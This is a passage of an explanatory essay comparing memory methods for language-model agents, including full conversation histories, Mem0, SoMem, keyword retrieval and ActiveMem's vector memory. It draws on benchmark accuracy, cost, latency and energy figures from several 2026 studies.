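Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared full conversation histories with Mem0, a memory product. GPT-5-nano extracted short facts from each conversation, and Mem0 retrieved the 20 facts most similar to each question. GPT-5-mini then answered from either these facts or the full conversation. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, which both built the memories and answered the questions. They also tested their own system, SoMem,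 in which the agent organises its own memory. Both studies used LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two benchmarks of questions about past conversations.

| Study | Benchmark | Full history | Mem0 | SoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | LoCoMo | 92.9% | 57.7% | – |
| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | LongMemEval | 82.4% | 49.0% | – |
| Fu and colleagues | LoCoMo | 84.2% | 80.3% | 89.0% |
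| Fu and colleagues | LongMemEval | 65.8% | 72.8% | 76.5% |

In the first study, Mem0 often failed because it had never stored the relevant detail. One question was how many days had passed between two museum visits. Mem0 had stored a note that the user liked art-themed day trips, but no dates, and the model answered zero. With the full conversation, the model correctly answered seven.

The second study found the opposite order on LongMemEval, and the difference in models is a likely reason. A stronger model extracted Mem0's facts, which probably made them more complete. Fu and colleagues also turned off reasoning in the answering model, whereas GPT-5-mini ran at its default settings. Without reasoning, the model with the full history did worst on questions that involved dates (42 percent) or combined several sessions (51 percent), the kinds most likely to need reasoning. *ZenBrain* (2026)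 reports a narrower gap on the same benchmark, with 52.2 percent for the full history and 47.7 percent for a retrieval memory that sent about a hundredth as many tokens per question.

Mem0 became cheaper than the full history after about ten questions, even with the full history's discount for repeated text. Extracting the facts from a conversation of 100,000 tokens cost about 4 cents, and each question then cost about a tenth of a cent. But Mem0 answered fewer questions correctly. After 20 questions, it had cost 7.0 cents, or 0.71 cents per correct answer, while the full history had cost 9.5 cents, or 0.57 cents per correct answer. At those rates, Mem0 would need about 37 questions to become cheaper per correct answer.

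### What self-organisation adds

SoMem keeps every original message in an archive that nobody can edit. The agent uses this archive to write documents on topics it chooses, such as a user's work history, and revises or regroups them as new messages arrive. Each statement has a date and a link to the messages that support it. Ordinary software checks the links, rejects any edit that breaks one, and builds a timeline and an index of cross-references from the accepted text. To answer a question, the agent can search and read the documents and the archive in any order.

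Fu and colleagues measured what each part contributed on LoCoMo's 1,540 questions by blocking access to it:

| What the agent could read | Correct |
|---|---|
| Everything | 89.0% |
| The archive, without the topic documents | 86.0% |
| The topic documents, without the archive | 80.3% |

The agent's own organisation of its memory raised the score by about 3 points, but losing the original messages lowered it by almost 9. With the archive alone, the agent still scored slightly higher than the model given the full history in a single input (84.2 percent). But the agent could search the archive for up to 20 turns, while the model with the full history had to answer at once, so the difference may come from the extra computation rather than the store.

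The choice of model mattered more than how the documents were organised. With DeepSeek V4 Flash writing and reading the documents, SoMem's score on LongMemEval rose from 76.5 to 90.2 percent. The software checks that a statement has a source, but not that the source supports it.

### Letting memory guide action

When a user asks about a past conversation, it is clear that the agent should look something up. In ordinary work, the agent often has to realise this for itself. Someone who asks for a camera lens may not mention that last week's camera accepts only one type.

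He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 701 tasks of this kind for *MemoryArena*, each divided into sessions that depend on earlier ones. The agent buys sets of compatible products, plans group trips, searches the web under a growing list of conditions, or proves a result in mathematics or physics from earlier lemmas. The researchers tested the same small GPT-5 model with its full history, with five memory products and with four retrieval systems.

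All the methods did badly. Averaged over the five kinds of task, the success rate was 16 percent with the full history, 12 to 14 percent with the memory products and 17 to 20 percent with the retrieval systems. No method completed a single group trip. The full history was the fastest, averaging 74 seconds per session, compared with 90 to 133 seconds for the others.

The one large difference was on web search, where a task produced about 122,000 tokens on average. The agent solved 6 percent of these tasks with its full history and 28 percent with a keyword search over old text. The average understates this difference because physics, with only 20 of the 701 tasks, counts as much as web search, with 221. If every task counts equally, the agent solved about 11 percent with keyword search and about 5 percent with its full history. Retrieval helped when the history was very long, and there is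 little sign that it helped otherwise.

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, used much shorter histories. A user mentions a fact, such as an agreed refund, in one session, and the agent needs it for a tool call in a later session. Without memory, the agent failed every task that depended on such a fact but completed 83 to 100 percent of the others.

In the hardest version, the fact changed between sessions, and the agent had to use the latest value. Resending the full history worked in 95 to 100 percent of these tasks, because the order of the messages showed which value was newer. Retrieval by similarity worked in only 35 to 70 percent, because it returned old and new values together. A summary that a model rewrote after every session worked in 70 to 100 percent, because the new value replaced the old one. Each of these figures comes from only about 20 tasks in one field,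 such as customer support.

In the tests of changed facts, the retrieval memory placed the correct value in the input in 55 tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30. This is ignored state, the failure that the reminder agent in the service tasks tries to catch. Agents given the full history had the same problem when they had to combine several facts. They succeeded in only 60 percent of such tasks in customer support, although every fact was in the input.

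The full history was also the most expensive method. On the simplest customer-support tasks, it cost 0.13 cents per session, compared with 0.07 for a store of extracted facts and 0.05 for no memory. Few developers would choose a less reliable method to save so little, but the histories covered only four to six short sessions, and the cost of resending them grows with every session.

### What it costs to build a memory

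Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory*, measured the computing costs of ten ways to handle an agent's history, including the full history itself. The histories were about 360,000 tokens long. GPT-4.1-mini took about 38 seconds per question with the full history and less than a tenth of a second with Mem0, and most of the memory systems were at least as accurate as the full history. (Averaged over a wider set of tasks, Mem0 took about 2.2 seconds.)

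These times don't include building the memory. To measure that, Omri and colleagues ran nine of the systems on a single graphics processor with the Qwen3-32B model. The table gives the total time six of them took to store five histories and answer 300 questions.

| System | What it stores | Correct | Total time | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Original text with a keyword index | 47.0% | 16 minutes | 4.1 kJ |
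| Embedding search | Original text with a similarity index | 39.8% | 14 minutes | 4.1 kJ |
| HippoRAG v2 | A graph of passages, names and facts | 44.3% | 44 minutes | 10.1 kJ |
| Mem0 | Short facts extracted by a model | 32.0% | 4.0 hours | 50.8 kJ |
| A-Mem | Linked notes that a model revises | 42.7% | 11.8 hours | 116.1 kJ |
| Letta | Whatever the model decides to write | 27.7% | 14.4 hours | 185.9 kJ |

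The systems that used a model to decide what to store took hours to build their memories, and none was as accurate as a keyword search of the original text. Omri and colleagues caution that many of their tests reward exact matches, which favours keyword search. On harder kinds of task, keyword search leads by less or falls behind. But GrepMem, SoMem's archive and the web searches in MemoryArena also support keeping the original text and searching it.

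Building memory slowly can also leave an agent with outdated information. In a simulation where a new session began every five seconds, Mem0, Letta and three other systems were still storing one session when the next began. Unless the agent waited, it worked from memory at least one session old. The keyword index took about a thousandth of a second to update, so it was always current. Five seconds is a short interval for a personal assistant, but a busy shop could easily produce events that fast.

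Some designs also use more tokens per session as the memory grows. In Letta, A-Mem and MIRIX, a model reads existing records before it adds or rewrites any. Their total token use therefore grows faster than the history itself, which is the problem external memory was supposed to avoid.

### Memory in vectors, weights or a recurrent state

The most direct challenge to the first premise is a model that isn't stateless, or one whose weights change while it is in use. *ActiveMem* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) challenges the premise only partly, because it keeps the language model frozen. It stores the model's past steps as vectors, arranged in a tree, instead of text. At each step, the software follows the branch most similar to the model's internal representation of the present situation. A small trained network turns the vectors along that branch into a prefix equivalent in length to two,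 four or eight tokens, and puts it in front of the model's input. The same network determines whether to add or change a vector in the tree.

The language model is still stateless, because its output depends only on its current input, which includes the prefix. The memory in ActiveMem is therefore still external, but the paper shows that external memory doesn't have to be text.

On MEM1's test with 16 questions, ActiveMem answered 2.83 correctly with a peak of 1,150 tokens, while MEM1 answered 1.97. The ActiveMem paper's text gives the same percentage savings over the 14B model as MEM1's, but the savings calculated from its table are slightly smaller. With Qwen3-8B, ActiveMem completed 95.6 percent of simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. The same model completed 85.6 percent after reinforcement learning on its weights, and 80.3 percent with the best memory that retrieved text.

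Better memory probably doesn't explain all of this. ActiveMem also raised Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 38.2 to 54.5 percent, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it only to 39.5. Answering a single exam question requires remembering little earlier work, so the trained prefix probably also improves the model's general performance. Household tasks and sets of 16 questions are also far shorter than the Pokémon runs or a week of programming.

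Changing the weights before use, as in the reinforcement learning that Wu and colleagues used for comparison, can teach an agent how to search a kitchen but can't record which drawer it opened a minute ago. Recording that in the weights would mean changing them during the task, and the provider would need to keep a separate version for each agent or user. XTX retrains a small model on an agent's best trajectories to carry experience between attempts, which is easier than tracking the current state of one task. Methods that store memory in weights or cached activations also need access to the model's internals, as *MemMachine* (2026) points out, so they don't work with most commercial models.

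The first premise does not hold for a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step. But the corridor experiments used small networks trained for a single task, and KV-Fold is a method for reading long texts, so neither shows that an internal state can support a language-model agent through thousands of varied steps.

Like a written summary, a recurrent state of fixed size can't preserve every value in a million tokens of records, so an agent that might need any of them would still benefit from a log. An internal state is also harder to correct. If the shop agent writes down a wrong price, its owner can correct it in the file, but nobody can simply look up a price in a vector or a set of weights.
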